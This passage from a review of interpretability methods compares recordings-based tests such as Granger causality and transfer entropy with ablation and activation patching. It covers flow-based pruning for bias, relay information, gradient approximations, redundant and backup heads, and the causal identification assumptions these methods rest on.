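Venkatesh and colleagues trained classifiers on biased data and studied the flow of two messages in each network: the correct label and a protected attribute, such as sex, that should not affect the decision. They measured bias as how accurately someone could guess the attribute from the network's output. They trained 100 copies of each network from different starting weights and estimated the flows on data held out of training. They defined the flow along a connection as the flow through its neuron multiplied by the size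 of the connection's weight. They then removed connections one at a time and measured the change in accuracy and bias.

The first network had three inputs and three hidden neurons and was trained on synthetic data. The researchers also used census records, from which the network predicted whether a person's income exceeded $50,000. In both cases, the larger a connection's flow, the more removing it tended to reduce accuracy or bias. The correlations were strongest for the first layer of connections, between $-0.35$ and $-0.77$, and were only $-0.03$ to $-0.20$ for the last layer.

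Part of this relation may come from the weights alone, since a connection with a larger weight tends to have a larger effect whatever information it carries. This objection applies less to a second experiment, which shrank weights gradually. When the researchers chose whole neurons by their ratio of bias flow to accuracy flow, without using the weights in the ranking, the results were about as good as for single connections or better.

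On the synthetic data, this gradual pruning reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points on average and lowered accuracy by 2 points. Ranking by the inverse ratio instead increased bias. On the census data, removing randomly chosen neurons or connections gave results between those of the two rankings. The flows therefore contained information about which parts to prune.

The relation for single connections almost disappeared in a larger network, which had five hidden layers of six neurons and classified handwritten digits. Correlations ranged from $-0.19$ to $+0.12$, so flow explained less than 4% of the variation in any layer. The $+0.12$ correlation was statistically significant, but in the wrong direction. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that removing one connection hardly affects a network of this size. Their estimator may also have contributed, because to save time they used a Gaussian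 approximation that had given erratic results on the nonlinear synthetic data. Pruning several neurons or connections by the ratio of flows still reduced bias faster than accuracy, so the flows may be more useful for choosing groups than for ranking individual connections.

Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, tested groups of neurons directly. Their measure, relay information, is the information that the correct digit, the network's answer and a chosen set of hidden neurons all share, given the remaining hidden neurons. They applied it to two digit classifiers with 20 hidden neurons each, an ordinary network and a composite of ten small networks. Each small network had two hidden neurons and was trained to recognise a single digit, so the researchers knew which neurons in the composite served which digit.

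They knocked out sets of neurons and regressed the resulting damage on relay information and set size. They report that relay information explained at least 75% of the variation in damage in the composite network and at least 45% in the ordinary one. The ordinary network is more relevant, because training does not usually assign two neurons to each digit. Both measures start from a named message, so these results do not show that transfer entropy between two heads would predict the effect of ablating one of them.

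### Recordings or interventions?

Recordings need few runs of the model and, unlike ablations, keep it in its ordinary states. The outcome of an intervention can also depend on how a researcher carries it out. Hintze and Adami give the example of a neuron that outputs 1 on every input. Fixing it at 1 has no effect, whereas fixing it at $-1$ may do considerable damage. Activation patching avoids arbitrary values, but it may still combine activations from two inputs in a way that no single input would produce.

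On the other side, a researcher can undo any intervention on an artificial network exactly, which is not always possible in a brain. The cost is also lower than the number of components suggests, because gradients can approximate many interventions at once. Let $\ell$ be a measure of the network's behaviour, such as the probability of the correct answer. Let $h_i$ be the activation of component $i$ on the original prompt, and $h'_i$ its activation on a second prompt. Replacing $h_i$ by $h'_i$ changes $\ell$ by approximately

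$$(h'_i - h_i)\cdot \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_i}$$

Two forward passes provide all the activations, and one backward pass provides all the derivatives. In the 32-layer model from the first section, these three passes per pair of prompts replace 1,024 separate patched runs. Estimating the effects of heads on other heads takes one backward pass from each target head. If each target is reduced to one number, 992 backward passes cover all 507,904 pairs of heads.

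This approximation assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change. A neuron that computes $\max(0,x)$ violates this assumption. Its derivative is zero at $x=-0.1$, so the gradient predicts no change, but if patching raises $x$ to 2, the neuron's output rises by 2. Actually patching the highest-scoring components can correct overestimates, but it may miss a component with a false score of zero.

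Searching for groups of components is harder. Ranking components one at a time takes at least one run per component on every prompt, and a greedy search, which adds the best remaining component at each step, takes many more. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) give each component a setting between 0 and 1 that mixes its normal activation with its activation on a changed prompt, such as one that replaces "she" with "he" in a sentence about a technician. They use gradients to adjust all the settings together, with a penalty that pushes most of them to 0 and the rest to 1.

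On GPT-2 medium, with a dataset for measuring gender bias, this method was 1.76 times as fast as ranking components individually and 229 times as fast as the greedy search. Its groups had a larger effect than the top-ranked individual components and almost as large an effect as the greedy search's groups.

For a single measure of behaviour, recordings save little computation. A Granger test on 400 prompts needs 400 forward passes. Gradient estimates for the same prompts need a few times as much computation, but they avoid the problem of common causes. Recordings save more for questions about all pairs of heads, and they are the only option for someone who has stored activations but no access to the model.

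### Redundant and backup components

Redundancy can make an observational test and an ablation agree on the wrong answer. Suppose two heads both output 1 on the half of prompts that contain a repeated name, and 0 otherwise. A later component outputs

$$Y = \min(1,\; X_1 + X_2)$$

The two heads are duplicates, so either is enough to produce the correct output. Ablating one has no effect, while ablating both removes the whole signal. The duplication also makes the transfer entropy from each head zero when conditioned on the other. Someone who ran single-head ablation and conditional transfer entropy on each head in turn would find no influence, and might take the agreement between the tests as confirmation. Without the conditioning, transfer entropy would be 1 bit for each head.

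Hintze and Adami saw a similar pattern in their ordinary network, where many neurons that relayed information about a digit were not essential. Redundancy may also explain some of the weak results for pruning. The two-class networks of Venkatesh and colleagues have two output neurons that provide the same information, and removing one connection in the last layer affects only one of them.

A backup component is inactive until another component fails. Let $M$ be a message of 0 or 1, let the primary head output $P = M$, and let the backup and the target compute

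$$B = \max(0,\; M - P) \qquad\qquad Y = P + B$$

In normal operation $B$ is always zero, so a test on recordings correctly finds that $P$ predicts $Y$ and that $B$ does not. But if a researcher ablates $P$, the backup $B$ outputs $M$ and $Y$ is unchanged. The ablation suggests that $P$ has no influence, although $P$ alone produced the output on every normal prompt. The test on recordings is therefore more accurate about normal operation than the ablation, but it cannot show that the backup exists. Wang and colleagues found such backup heads in their GPT-2 small circuit for completing sentences with the right name.

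Srinivasan and Stevens (2011), in *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study*, argued from the crab experiments that the mechanisms that keep a circuit working when its properties change also make Granger analysis fail.

Ablating the two duplicates together shows their influence, as does ablating the primary head together with its backup. Yan and colleagues compared the effect of intervening on two components at once with the sum of their separate effects. In GPT-2 small, the two differed markedly for some pairs of attention heads and some pairs of MLP layers. Some joint effects were larger than the sum and others smaller, so scores for single components do not reliably predict the effect of intervening on a group. However, checking every group is impossible, and a researcher who ablates the wrong pair will still miss the redundancy.

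### What a causal reading assumes

Whether a result supports a causal claim depends on identification assumptions, the conditions under which the data establish the claim. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers should list these assumptions, give evidence for each and explain how the conclusions would change if one failed. None of the ten papers they examined had a section devoted to identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. An audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but that is weak evidence because the coders saw only abstracts and basic publication details.

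Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind activation patching. The chosen components must account for all the causal paths, patching must not activate a route that is normally dormant, and the measure of behaviour must reflect the property of interest. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had shown that the second assumption can fail, because patching a direction in a model's activations can change the model's behaviour as expected even when that behaviour does not normally depend on the direction.

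These assumptions are necessary for claiming that a set of components explains a behaviour. Showing only that one head can affect another on a particular prompt requires fewer assumptions. If a researcher changes the first head's output, reruns the same prompt and sees the second head's output change, the first change caused the second, because a deterministic network has no other source of variation.

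A positive Granger or transfer entropy test supports even this modest claim only under several assumptions, which follow from the problems described earlier.

| Assumption | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The network has a path from source to target | The architecture rules one out, as from upper to lower layers in a fixed text |
| The conditioning set accounts for every common cause and creates no false link | The link disappears when another earlier component enters the set |
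| The model captures how the source and the target depend on the conditioning set | The link disappears under a more flexible model |
| The source still varies once the conditioning set is known | The conditioning set predicts the source almost perfectly |
| The prompts represent the inputs of interest | The link is absent in another collection of texts |

A researcher can check the first assumption from the architecture and the last by repeating the test on other texts. The second and fourth conflict in a transformer, because a conditioning set that covers every common cause can also determine the source. If a link disappears as the set grows, the added components may have been common causes, or they may have determined the source so closely that the test could no longer detect a real link. A researcher cannot always distinguish these cases from the recordings, but can do so by changing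 the source's activation and running the prompts again, because the researcher then controls how the source varies.
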